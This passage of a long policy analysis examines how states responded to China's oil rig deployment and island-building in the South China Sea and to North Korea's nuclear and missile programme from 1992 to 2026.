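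Ships on both sides rammed each other, and the Chinese also used water cannon. In the first week Hanoi counted eight damaged ships and six injured crew members. One of its vessels lost an engine and was left with a ten-foot hole in the hull. Beijing counted 171 Vietnamese rammings by 8 May and more than 500 by 16 May. On 26 May a Vietnamese fishing boat sank after a collision, and nearby fishermen rescued its crew of ten. Each government blamed the other for the collision. The Vietnamese repaired their ships at sea so they could go back in, and their officials said Vietnam would not fire first.

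Anti-Chinese protests in Vietnam turned into riots on 13 May. Crowds attacked factories with Chinese characters in their names, though many of these belonged to Taiwanese or South Korean companies. They damaged more than 400 factories, and a Chinese construction company reported that four of its workers had died. Large numbers of police then moved into the main cities to end the demonstrations.

None of this stopped the drilling. The rig began work on 13 May while its escorts kept Vietnamese ships at least six nautical miles away, and it moved to a second site 23 miles to the northeast on 27 May. Washington had ruled out intervening. It criticised China, urged both sides to show restraint and promised Vietnam's coastguard $18 million. By the time a senior Chinese official, Yang Jiechi, visited Hanoi on 18 June, the rig had raised its equipment and 18 of the escorts had left. On 15 July the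 Chinese oil company announced that the work was complete, and the rig left for Hainan a month before the end date China had repeatedly given.

Beijing said the operation had finished as scheduled and that its end had "nothing to do with any external factor". Green and colleagues think Vietnam's persistence and acceptance of risk appear to have convinced China to leave early. The early departure is not conclusive evidence of this, because the rig had worked at both sites and reportedly found signs of oil and gas, and exploration can finish ahead of time. A typhoon was also approaching, and it struck Hainan three days later. The typhoon could explain why the rig left in mid-July but not its later movements, which are probably better evidence that Vietnam's resistance had some effect. The rig returned to the northwestern part of the sea in June 2015 and twice in early 2016, and each time it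 stayed on the Chinese side of a line midway between the two mainland coasts (ignoring the Paracels).

During the same months, Vietnam did not send ships against the dredgers in the Spratlys, which it also claims. It had the same navy and faced the same opponent in both places, so weakness alone cannot explain why it confronted only the rig. One difference is that the rig was in waters where Vietnam had already marked out oil blocks and had sent 30 ships to disrupt a Chinese survey in 2007. Another is that China already occupied the reefs it was enlarging, and Vietnam was enlarging its own.

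The two projects also put different burdens on China. A drilling rig stays exposed for as long as it works, so China had to draw escorts from all over the country, and one cutter reportedly spent 80 days guarding the operation. China could end the deployment at any time by towing the rig away and declaring the work finished. A new island needs protection mainly during construction, but China cannot tow it away afterwards.

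### Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal is a triangle of reefs and rocks around a lagoon, about 120 nautical miles west of the main Philippine island, Luzon. Chinese and Philippine ships confronted each other there for about two months in 2012. The Philippine ships left, and China has controlled the shoal since then but has not built an island on it. China already has air and radar coverage from the Paracels and the Spratlys, and an airfield and radar at Scarborough would extend it to the northeastern part of the sea, close to Manila and to bases that American forces use.

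In early 2016 American officers thought Scarborough would be next. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, told reporters in March that Chinese ships seemed to be surveying the area and that it might be the next site for reclamation. In April the *South China Morning Post* quoted an unnamed source close to the Chinese military as saying construction would start within the year.

The United States reacted earlier and more specifically at Scarborough Shoal than it had in the Spratlys. The Financial Times reported that Obama had privately warned Xi in Washington on 31 March of serious consequences if China built there. On 19 April four American attack aircraft and two helicopters flew near the shoal from a base in the Philippines. In June Carter warned publicly that reclamation at the shoal would lead to actions by the United States and others that would raise tensions and isolate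 China. The warnings did not specify the response, but they named a place, the first came from the president, and both came before China had built any new land there. The Philippines, unlike Vietnam, is also an American treaty ally.

No dredgers came, and many people in Washington have since treated this as a success for deterrence. But China never said it would build there, so nobody outside its government knows whether the warnings changed its plans. Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines on 30 June 2016, played down the tribunal's ruling in July and visited Beijing in October, after which Filipino fishermen were able to work near the shoal again. China had good reason not to spoil this improvement in relations by building an island, whatever Obama had told Xi. It could also get some of the advantages of possession by keeping coastguard ships at the shoal.

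The absence of an island is stronger evidence that Obama's warning worked if China would otherwise have been likely to build one. Suppose for simplicity that warnings like his either always work or never do, and that someone thinks the two equally likely. If China had a 50% chance of building without a warning, seeing no construction should raise this person's confidence that warnings work from 50% to about 67%. If the chance was 90%, confidence should rise to about 91%. The public evidence for a Chinese plan was some survey activity and an anonymous source, which seems to justify putting the chance of building somewhere between 50% and 90%.

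Another scare followed in March 2017, when Chinese media quoted a local official on plans for an environmental monitoring station at Scarborough. Duterte said that the Philippines could not stop China and that even the Americans had not been able to. Beijing then called the report mistaken, and no station was built. Whatever restrained China therefore continued to do so after the president who gave the warnings had left office.

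Since then China has tightened its hold by other means. It published the limits of a territorial sea around the shoal in November 2024 and declared a national nature reserve there in September 2025. Between those dates, a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coastguard cutter collided nearby while chasing a Philippine patrol ship.

Reuters' *Satellite images show suspected structure at disputed South China Sea atoll* (2026) reported that a structure appeared at the entrance to the lagoon in late May 2026 and was gone in later pictures. Philippine forces then spotted a floating structure with people on it, and Manila protested. On 9 June, Associated Press' *The Philippines protests China’s floating ‘structure’ on the disputed South China Sea* (2026) reported that officials feared it was a step towards an island base. A Chinese spokesman replied that any activity there, "including scientific research",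 was the right of a sovereign state. Two days later, *Mystery platform?* (Zhou, 2026) reported that China said it had been carrying out research.

China has given harmless explanations for its first structures on a reef before. In 1988 it established itself at Fiery Cross with what it called an ocean observation station, and in the 1990s it described its first huts on Mischief Reef as shelters for fishermen. Observers quoted in *'Not a single inch'* (Robles, 2026) thought Beijing might be returning to this "old playbook". *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes a long Chinese habit of expanding from small buoys and instruments.

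The American warnings of 2016 concerned land reclamation. A floating research platform that China can remove within days falls well short of that, so it lets Beijing test reactions without openly defying anyone. Manila decided not to interfere with the dredgers in the Spratlys, and it seems to have learned from that. In June 2026 it vowed to block any structures at Scarborough.

### Antelope Reef

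China began dredging again in October 2025, at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. The reef had been one of China's smallest outposts and is its first significant new island since 2017, according to AMTI (2026). It lies 162 nautical miles from the naval and air bases at Sanya, on Hainan, and 216 from the Vietnamese city of Da Nang.

The public followed this work much more closely than the first Spratly sites. Outsiders could use frequent images from commercial and European satellites, and researchers posted their findings on social media. Damien Symon, who tracks military activity from public sources, noticed signs of work in December and publicised them in early January. Rahmat (2026), in *China begins constructing new island in South China Sea*, compared a November image, in which the reef looked largely undisturbed, with a January one that showed visible changes. Later images were detailed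 enough for analysts to identify departing dredgers, a 680-metre wharf, two concrete plants and a patrol ship at its berth.

Better pictures did not bring earlier public protests. In the Spratlys, Manila first protested when about 1.6% of the eventual land existed. At Antelope Reef, Hanoi condemned the work on 21 March 2026, several days after AMTI had measured about 1,490 acres of new land there. The island was already full size by then, as the final figure was 1,458 acres. Hanoi may have complained privately before that date, and it mentioned representations to Beijing. China built Antelope at nearly twice the average monthly rate of the whole Spratly campaign, so a warning that came two months earlier than at Johnson South still left less time to act.

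China gave much the same answer as in 2015. Its foreign ministry said that the Paracels were undisputed Chinese territory and that the construction would improve living conditions and help the local economy (Radio Free Asia, *Vietnam protests China’s development of disputed reef in South China Sea*, 2026). State media promised weather forecasting and scientific research. In August, *Why is China carrying out island‑reef construction at Lingyang Jiao?* (Fan and Feng, 2026), which uses the reef's Chinese name, quoted experts who said no other country had the right to criticise. The same month, AsiaOne published a Reuters report about new installations on Yagong, an islet near Antelope, and Vietnam demanded an end to the activity in the Paracels.

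The war with Iran took up much of Washington's attention and naval strength in 2026. In April two American destroyers crossed the Strait of Hormuz without coordinating with Iran, in what an official called a freedom-of-navigation operation (Axios, *U.S. warships cross Strait of Hormuz for first time*, 2026), and by May American forces were blockading Iranian ports. American remarks about the South China Sea were more general. In July Kevin Kim, the US ambassador to ASEAN, said that the principle at stake in Hormuz applied there too (Nik Nurfaqih Nik Will, *US Reaffirms Freedom Of Navigation As Key To Global Trade, Security*, 2026). Nothing Washington did interrupted the work at Antelope Reef.

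The war only partly explains this, because it began at the end of February. If China added land at an even pace between October and March, more than four-fifths of the island existed before the first strike on Iran. By then the dredging had been in the news for about seven weeks. American officials also had less reason to object than in the Spratlys, because China had held the whole Paracel group for half a century and no American ally claimed any of it.

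The island also did not seem to change very much. AMTI expected "incremental, rather than monumental" gains, since China already has an air and naval base on nearby Woody Island. A finished base at Antelope would bring radar and other sensors closer to Vietnam and give Chinese ships and aircraft more space and a spare base in the north of the sea. Some analysts consider the site more important. Ben Lewis, who runs the data platform PLATracker, called it "ideally placed" for a conflict over Taiwan, and the Singapore-based scholar Collin Koh thought it could help protect China's missile submarines, according to AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026). The features that made the island valuable to China, such as its closeness to Hainan, would also have made it dangerous to interfere with.

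At Antelope, governments could no longer say, as they plausibly could about the Spratlys in 2014, that they did not know where the dredging would lead. Analysts identified the straight northwestern shore as a likely runway while the dredgers were still there, and they were apparently right. AMTI's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef* described digging in August along 4,300 feet of that shore, to the same width as China's other runways in the sea, and what looked like the foundation of a large hangar. By 25 September crews were grading the strip and cranes were compacting the ground. Lewis expected paving in the first half of 2027 and a first landing by the middle of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026). China had still not acknowledged that it was building a military base. In November CNA's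 *Beijing bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* (2026) gave the runway's length as nearly 3 kilometres.

### The islands that China did not stop

Vietnam has become the second-largest island builder in the South China Sea. It began dredging at its small and medium-sized Spratly outposts in 2021, and by spring 2026 its total had reached about 2,771 acres, according to AMTI's *Keeping Score*. It added 534 of those acres in the last year. Its total is nearly four-fifths of the 3,500 acres that CSIS now credits to China's Spratly campaign. Vietnam's outposts have 15 harbours, 11 of them new, and an airstrip. The largest, Barque Canada Reef, has a radio beacon that can probably guide aircraft up to 100 nautical miles away.

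China was in a much stronger position to stop Vietnam's island-building than any government had been to stop China's. It claims all of these reefs, so it had no policy of neutrality to respect. It has the region's largest coastguard and a militia of fishing boats, and after 2017 it could send both from three large bases in the same island group. Yet according to CSIS's *The Ripple Effects of Vietnam’s Island-Building in the South China Sea*, the coastguard and militia did not try to interfere, and Beijing said little in public beyond mildly restating its claim.

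CSIS suggests that Beijing may have concluded that it could not stop Hanoi without an unacceptable risk of escalation. Beijing may also have feared pushing Vietnam towards the Philippines, which has been strengthening its American alliance and organising regional opposition to China since 2022. Similar concerns held Washington back in 2015, so American neutrality, alliance politics and the Obama administration's temperament cannot fully explain its restraint.

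China had shown similar restraint before, on a smaller scale. The Philippines keeps a few troops on a rusting warship that it ran aground at Second Thomas Shoal in 1999. When the Philippines repaired the ship in 2015, a Chinese spokesperson warned that China "reserves the right to take further actions", but China did nothing to disrupt the repairs, according to Green and colleagues.

The other claimants have also said little about Vietnam's building, and some have decent reasons. CSIS notes that nobody expects Vietnam to use its bases to restrict navigation or to challenge other countries' fishing and drilling. Vietnam does not have enough ships to do so. The Philippines also values Vietnam's support within ASEAN, even though Vietnam's dredging weakens a case that the Philippines has considered bringing against China over reef damage. AMTI thinks Vietnam's new bases will probably change conditions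 in the sea more than Antelope Reef will, unless China expands other islands or equips Antelope very differently from its existing bases.

China's restraint towards Vietnam was also selective. While the Vietnamese dredgers were working, the Chinese coastguard was harassing the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States. Vietnam has no such treaty, so fear of the American navy cannot explain why China treated it more gently. Part of the reason may be that in 2014 Hanoi kept sending small ships against much larger ones for weeks, and Beijing would have had to expect the same around every reef where it tried to stop a dredger.

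## North Korea up to its first nuclear test, 1992 to 2006

North Korea had a much stronger deterrent than Vietnam's small ships, because thousands of its guns and rocket launchers could reach Seoul, the South Korean capital. This helps to explain why nobody bombed its nuclear plants. The United States halted North Korea's plutonium production for eight years without bombing, by negotiating a freeze in 1994. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, after the freeze had collapsed.

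### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when some of the uranium in the fuel rods absorbs neutrons. Operators remove the spent rods, cool them in a pond and send them to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves them and separates the plutonium chemically. Much of this is visible from above. A running reactor gives off heat and often a plume of steam, and the plume stops when the reactor shuts down for unloading. Spent rods are so radioactive that crews must move them in heavy shielded containers, usually by truck, to the reprocessing plant, a large building with thick walls.

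Uranium enrichment is easier to hide than plutonium production. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 93% for a weapon. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) cites physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that the simplest kind of uranium bomb takes about 60 kilograms of this material, or three years' work for 1,300 good centrifuges. A plutonium bomb takes about 6 kilograms of plutonium. But centrifuges can stand in an ordinary-looking hall or a tunnel, and they need no reactor, cooling pond or radioactive fuel. American agencies learned of North Korea's enrichment effort largely from the materials it was buying.

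### What the inspectors found

North Korea built its first plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, about 75 kilometres north of Pyongyang, and had it running by the second half of the 1980s. The reactor was small, rated at 5 megawatts, and supplied no power grid. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members are not making weapons, until 1992. By then the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two countries had cancelled that year's Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise.

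North Korea's declaration did not match what the inspectors found at the sites. Wertz (2018), in *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*, writes that the discrepancies suggested the country had secretly produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons between 1989 and 1991. The CIA reached a similar estimate in 1993 but did not say that North Korea had built a bomb. An American intelligence report in December 2001 restated the 1993 finding as if the CIA had said so.

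In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of two storage sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and on 12 March, three days after that year's US-South Korean military exercise, Team Spirit, began, it gave ninety days' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *North Korea Policy* (Minnich, 2017), American and North Korean diplomats agreed on a joint statement on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal.

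American officials had considered force even before this. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2017) show that George H. W. Bush's administration suspected North Korea of negotiating in bad faith but still thought talks were the best course, and that even Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, rejected military action. The dispute over past plutonium also distracted from the larger problem that North Korea was building two bigger reactors and a second reprocessing line. According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, these would have let it make up to 30 more bombs a year. Punishing North Korea for a bomb or two's worth of old plutonium would not have stopped that construction.

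### June 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading the small reactor, although Washington had warned it not to do this without inspectors present. A Department of Defense note of 19 May mentions newspaper reports that the IAEA had verified the unloading. The 8,000 spent rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Technicians unloaded them in a way that made it hard for inspectors to work out how the reactor had run in earlier years, and so how much plutonium North Korea might already have. The United States broke off talks.

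The Pentagon prepared a strike on the nuclear site at Yongbyon. Ashton Carter, who demanded a halt to China's dredging as defence secretary two decades later, was then an assistant secretary and helped to plan it. In FRONTLINE's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003), he described how planners studied each building to find the point where a precision weapon would destroy it. They were confident that they could wreck the reactor and bury the plutonium without spreading a radioactive cloud, and Carter expected the attack to set the programme back many years. The chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, had lower expectations. He recalls in Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025) that nobody thought a strike would end the programme, and that the idea was to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations.

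The difficulty was what North Korea might do next. The Pentagon estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in the first three months, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, as cited by iNFOnews. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites a later Pentagon estimate of 300,000 to 500,000 military casualties in the first ninety days, plus hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. In April 1994 the South Korean defence minister told his American counterpart, William Perry, that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable released by the National Security Archive (2014).

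These estimates assumed a war, which a strike might not have started. But on the first set of figures, even a one-in-ten chance of war meant an expected 54,000 military casualties, and planners thought war much more likely than that. American officials would have been taking this risk on South Korea's behalf, to delay the North's nuclear program for an uncertain length of time. Ashton Carter still thought the risk worth taking, because he considered a nuclear-armed North Korea a disaster.

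Perry set the plan aside without rejecting it. In FRONTLINE's *William Perry* (2003), he explains that he wanted to try other measures first, beginning with severe sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. On 16 June he was showing President Clinton three options for reinforcing American troops in South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and leader, had offered to stop work at Yongbyon in return for a light-water reactor, a type less suited to making bomb material. According to Washington Monthly, Carter had gone well beyond his instructions and announced the terms live on CNN after giving Clinton a few minutes' notice. Clinton accepted them as a basis for talks.

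Perry called his approach "coercive diplomacy", and the threat of force may have helped produce the offer. Kim had other reasons to want a deal, since he had lost his Soviet subsidies and China and Russia had established relations with South Korea. The timing alone doesn't show how much the threat contributed.

### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building the two larger reactors, and agreed to seal the 8,000 rods in cans and leave them in a cooling pond. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to check compliance. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and the United States was to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready. The two sides also promised to move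 towards normal relations.

The agreement postponed the hardest questions. North Korea did not have to account for its old plutonium or open undeclared sites until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. It had until the completion of the second new reactor to dismantle its old ones. This let the freeze start at once, but every delay in construction also put off full inspection.

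There were many delays. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many of them thought Clinton had paid off a blackmailer. Perry found the first $10 million to $15 million for oil in a Pentagon emergency fund, and Congress criticised him for it. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' cost. The consortium was still pouring concrete for the first reactor in August 2002. Washington offered to open liaison offices in the two capitals, but North Korea blocked the plan, perhaps hoping to make the Americans hurry.

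The freeze itself held. In *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Harvard Magazine, 2003), Ashton Carter writes that on-site inspectors verified it for eight years, until the autumn of 2002. Pollack reports that in 2001 senior officials in George W. Bush's administration, which disliked the agreement, acknowledged that North Korea was keeping to it.

Estimates of what the freeze prevented vary. Ashton Carter thought that without it North Korea would have had several tens of weapons by 2003. Perry's figure, from an article quoted in Taylor's *Bush Has Botched North Korea. Would Kerry Do Better?*, was 50 to 100. Both numbers depend on the two larger reactors, which Pollack says could together have yielded about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 weapons. North Korea might not have finished them on time, since its economy was collapsing and a famine in the mid-1990s killed perhaps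 2.5 million people. A more cautious estimate includes only the plutonium in the 8,000 rods already in the pond, enough for five or six bombs. North Korea could have extracted it within months but did not touch it for eight years. It also never resumed building the larger reactors.

The Agreed Framework was therefore a response in the sense used here, because it stopped a buildup that was well under way. It relied on incentives as well as pressure, which made it easy to attack as a reward for bad behaviour.

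The agreement also gave the Americans some means of checking suspicions about other sites. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea first demanded money for a visit, then let in an American team in May 1999, and the United States greatly increased its food aid. The Americans found no nuclear activity then or on a second visit a year later.

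By then Washington was paying attention again after some years of neglect. Ashton Carter said the United States "had fallen asleep on the North Korea issue" because officials were so relieved at the freeze that they moved on to other work. Their attention returned when a North Korean rocket flew over Japan in August 1998. Perry led a policy review, North Korea suspended long-range missile tests in 1999, and the two governments came close to a missile agreement in late 2000. Clinton had time for only one more major peace effort before leaving office, and he chose the Middle East.

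### The accusation of 2002

Washington had seen signs since the late 1990s that North Korea was interested in enriching uranium, but they were scattered and did not point to an enrichment plant. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, knew of firmer evidence before he met North Korea's foreign minister in July 2002, and he later said that the administration had still wanted to move forward with the North Koreans. Others in the administration did not want to. According to an Arms Control Association review of the former envoy Charles Pritchard's memoir, the hard-liners seized on the new intelligence estimate.

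In early October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, flew to Pyongyang and told officials that they must dismantle the enrichment programme before relations could improve. He gave them no detailed evidence. The officials at first denied the charge, but the next day a more senior official, Kang Sok Ju, replied that North Korea was entitled to have nuclear weapons. Kelly's team debated what this meant and decided it was an admission. North Korea later denied having admitted anything, but on 25 October its foreign ministry offered to settle American security concerns in return for a nonaggression treaty. The administration said it would talk to North Korea but not negotiate.

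The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Critics doubted this from the start. Arms Control Wonk (2007) cites 2003 newspaper reports in which an American intelligence official was sceptical, and *Did North Korea Cheat?* argues that the administration presented a worst case based on sketchy data as fact. The CIA's suspicion was partly right, since North Korea showed visiting Americans a modern centrifuge hall in 2010. That does not confirm its 2002 account, because the hall appeared eight years later and the agency had never identified a finished plant.

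Whether North Korea had broken the Agreed Framework depended on how one read it. The freeze covered the reactors and their related facilities. But North Korea had also promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced enrichment, so a secret enrichment programme at least violated the spirit of the deal. The administration suspended oil deliveries in November, with South Korean and Japanese consent. Perry later said that both sides could have continued with the agreement until the deliveries stopped, and that ending them set off the new crisis.

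On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it would restart its reactors. The next day it asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and between 21 and 24 December its own technicians removed or disabled them. On 27 December it announced that it was expelling the inspectors. By then it had loaded 2,000 fresh fuel rods into a reactor. On 10 January 2003 it became the first country to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

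### The same rods again

According to In These Times' *Making Enemies*, North Korea told a visiting American delegation, which included the physicist Siegfried Hecker, that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods in the pond between mid-January and the end of June 2003. If so, its plutonium stock grew from perhaps one or two bombs' worth to between six and eight.

This was no surprise to Washington. On 3 March, while the work was going on, Ashton Carter told FRONTLINE that the North Koreans had moved the rods and were restarting the reactor, "unresisted by us". He warned that they were creating a fait accompli while the United States was busy with Al Qaeda and Iraq. He also complained that the administration had no strategy and had not made clear to North Korea what it would not accept. Bush officials avoided setting a red line. They called the confrontation a "serious situation", refused to call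 it a crisis, and said that North Korea's neighbours were better placed to persuade it.

Pollack gives several reasons for this passivity. The administration was preparing to invade Iraq and did not want a second war. It had no military option that would reliably end the programme, and bombing the reprocessing plant would probably have provoked an attack on South Korea. It also thought a few North Korean bombs would not change the military balance much. Some officials expected isolation to weaken North Korea or even bring its government down.

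These were the same rods that had brought the two countries close to war in 1994, and Seoul was as exposed to attack in 2003 as it had been then. The danger to Seoul explains why the United States did not bomb Yongbyon in either year, but not why it offered a deal in 1994 and refused to negotiate in early 2003. The Iraq war explains some of that difference, and so does the Bush administration's view that Clinton's bargaining had been demeaning and a mistake.

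### From the joint statement to the test

The United States returned to talks in April 2003, when it met with China and North Korea. These talks grew into the Six Party Talks, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear programmes and return to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the other five governments promised food and energy. They put off its demand for light-water reactors until "an appropriate time".

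Shortly before the talks concluded, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern for handling North Korea's illicit earnings. The Treasury had its own reasons to act, since North Korea was earning money from drugs and counterfeiting. Macau's government froze about $25 million of North Korean money at the bank. After signing the statement, North Korea objected to the freeze and to the vague promise about reactors, and the talks stalled. Wertz thinks divisions inside the administration kept its diplomacy and financial pressure from working together.

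In July 2006 North Korea ended its moratorium on long-range missile tests, and on 9 October it tested a nuclear device. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to halt work at Yongbyon again in exchange for fuel oil, and the United States arranged the return of the $25 million. The United States had been supplying fuel oil in return for a similar freeze in 2002, but since then North Korea had made enough plutonium for several more bombs and carried out a test.

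### Could North Korea have been talked out of it?

Hecker visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 and saw much of its nuclear complex. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin argue that North Korea pursued diplomacy with the United States and a bomb at the same time, keeping each in case the other failed. At what Hecker calls hinge points, Washington made decisions without weighing their technical consequences and pushed North Korea towards the bomb. By Hecker's count, North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2001 and close to fifty some twenty years later. He also blames Pyongyang for speeding up its nuclear work when diplomacy needed more time.

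The oil cutoff of 2002 fits this description well. The administration was worried about a uranium plant that the CIA thought was at least three years from operating. Ending the deal left North Korea free to extract enough plutonium for five or six bombs within months. Comparing the two dates would have given officials a strong reason to keep the freeze while arguing about uranium. The bank action of 2005 is a weaker example, because the joint statement was vague and might have failed over the reactors anyway.

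Other people think that North Korea would have kept pursuing a bomb whatever Washington did. Denny Roy, in The Diplomat's *North Korea Goes Nuclear*, emphasises its determination. Its atomic research dates back to 1952, and a bomb offered it safety from attack, prestige at home and attention abroad. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, but they depended on the United States, whereas North Korea did almost no trade with it. Wertz describes a more suspicious version of this view, in which North Korea made concessions only to reduce pressure and gain time.

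There is substantial evidence that North Korea cheated. Its first declaration to inspectors was apparently false. It pursued enrichment while the freeze was in force, and from as early as 1997 it may have been helping Syria to build a reactor suited to making plutonium. An IAEA official said in 1997 that North Korea had "not fully accepted" the agency's safeguards. But the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and Minnich counts three occasions on which North Korea reliably froze its nuclear activities and missile launches. It also continued its pause in long-range missile tests until 2006, three years after the agreement with Washington had collapsed.

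Most of this evidence fits both accounts. A government hedging against American hostility would have kept a secret uranium programme, and so would one that never meant to disarm. Hecker's impression that North Korean leaders were sincere comes partly from officials who, as he acknowledges, used his visits to send messages to Washington. The best test would have been to complete the new reactors, since North Korea would then have had to open its undeclared sites and dismantle Yongbyon, or openly refuse, but the reactors were never finished. Joel Wit, a former American diplomat, puts much of the blame on Washington in his history *Fallout*. According to Sino-NK's *North Korea’s Place on the Chessboard* (2026), he argues that successive administrations failed to find a coherent and consistent strategy.

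The freeze was valuable in 2002 whether or not Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father, was sincere. It kept an accommodation possible if he wanted one, and it confined him to the slower route if he was cheating. But to keep it, the administration would have had to go on sending oil to a government it believed was breaking its word, and to ask a hostile Congress for the money each year.

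## North Korea from first test to arsenal, 2006 to 2026

The freeze that North Korea agreed to in February 2007 lasted about two years. Once North Korea had its $25 million back, it let IAEA inspectors return to Yongbyon to watch the shutdown, and in October it promised to disable the plants and declare all its nuclear programmes. According to Wertz, the declaration it submitted in June 2008 covered plutonium but left out uranium enrichment, work on weapons and help to other countries. North Korea demolished the reactor's cooling tower soon afterwards but would not sign a written agreement on how inspectors could check the rest. In early 2009 it launched a long-range rocket, and after the Security Council condemned the launch, it expelled the inspectors, who have not returned. The deal had still interrupted plutonium production.

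### Six tests and a longer reach

North Korea has set off six nuclear devices, all underground at Punggye-ri in the northeast. Open Nuclear Network's *Backgrounder* treats the first test as a partial success, though many people took it for a failure. North Korea had told Chinese officials to expect 4 kilotons (the force of 4,000 tonnes of TNT). The yield was roughly 1 kiloton, possibly from a compact device of the kind that fits on a missile. The yields in the table are Yao and colleagues' estimates from seismic records, which *North Korea Nuclear Tests* reproduces. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

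| Date | Yield in kilotons | What North Korea claimed | What outsiders thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.5 | A successful test | A partial success |
| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | Progress towards more powerful weapons | A clear improvement |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | A smaller, lighter device | Perhaps a uranium bomb, but air samples were inconclusive |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | A hydrogen bomb | Too weak for one, perhaps an ordinary bomb boosted with fusion fuel |
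| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | A standard warhead for missiles | Perhaps uranium, or uranium and plutonium together |
| 3 September 2017 | 109 ± 49 | A hydrogen bomb for an intercontinental missile | Probably true |

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the tremor it causes, and the conversion is rough. *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, gives a common formula, magnitude = 0.75 × log(yield) + *k*, where *k* depends on the test site. Seismologists usually determine *k* from explosions of known yield, but they have none for Punggye-ri. NORSAR measured the 2017 test at magnitude 6.1 and estimated its yield at 250 kilotons. Raising *k* by 0.27 would lower that estimate to the 109 kilotons in the table. Both figures are several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

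North Korea's missiles improved over the same years. The country had long been able to hit South Korea and Japan. In 2017 it tested the Hwasong-12, which may reach the American island of Guam, and then two intercontinental missiles, the Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15. The Hwasong-15 appeared able to reach the whole continental United States. A warhead must also survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) still found no public evidence of a working nuclear warhead for these missiles. But an American official told Congress in April 2026 that the North's nuclear forces were "increasingly capable of targeting the U.S. Homeland" (Congressional Research Service, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*, 2026).

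### Patience, sanctions, threats and summits

President Obama took office willing to talk to North Korea, but within months it had launched a rocket and tested a nuclear bomb. He told his advisers that he wanted to "break the cycle of provocation, extortion, and reward". Hillary Clinton, his secretary of state, called the resulting policy "strategic patience". Washington would hold high-level talks only if North Korea showed it was serious about disarming, and would add pressure after each provocation. Supporters thought this was the least bad option. Critics said it relied on the hope that the succession in Pyongyang would go wrong, but Kim Jong Un took over from his father in December 2011 and kept control. North Korea carried out four of its six nuclear tests during Obama's presidency.

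The main attempt at a bargain in those years was the Leap Day deal of 29 February 2012. The United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food aid, and North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and readmit inspectors. The two governments announced the deal in separate statements. North Korea soon said it would launch a satellite. It did not count this as a missile test, but the United States did and cancelled the food aid when the launch went ahead in April. The deal collapsed before inspectors could return, so it did nothing to slow the programme.

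In early 2015 North Korea offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States and South Korea cancelled their joint military exercises. The offer would have left North Korea's centrifuges running, and the Obama administration ignored it. In 2018 President Trump accepted a very similar arrangement, after North Korea had carried out three more nuclear tests, including its largest.

The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them repeatedly. Until 2016 the sanctions left most ordinary trade alone, and North Korea's economy grew modestly as its business with China expanded. Those ties also made it easier to buy weapons parts. A 2016 resolution restricted civilian exports such as coal for the first time, and the 2017 resolutions aimed to cut off nearly all of the country's foreign earnings. These later sanctions hurt, since Kim asked for relief from them in particular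 in 2019, but they came when he was close to finishing the weapons he wanted.

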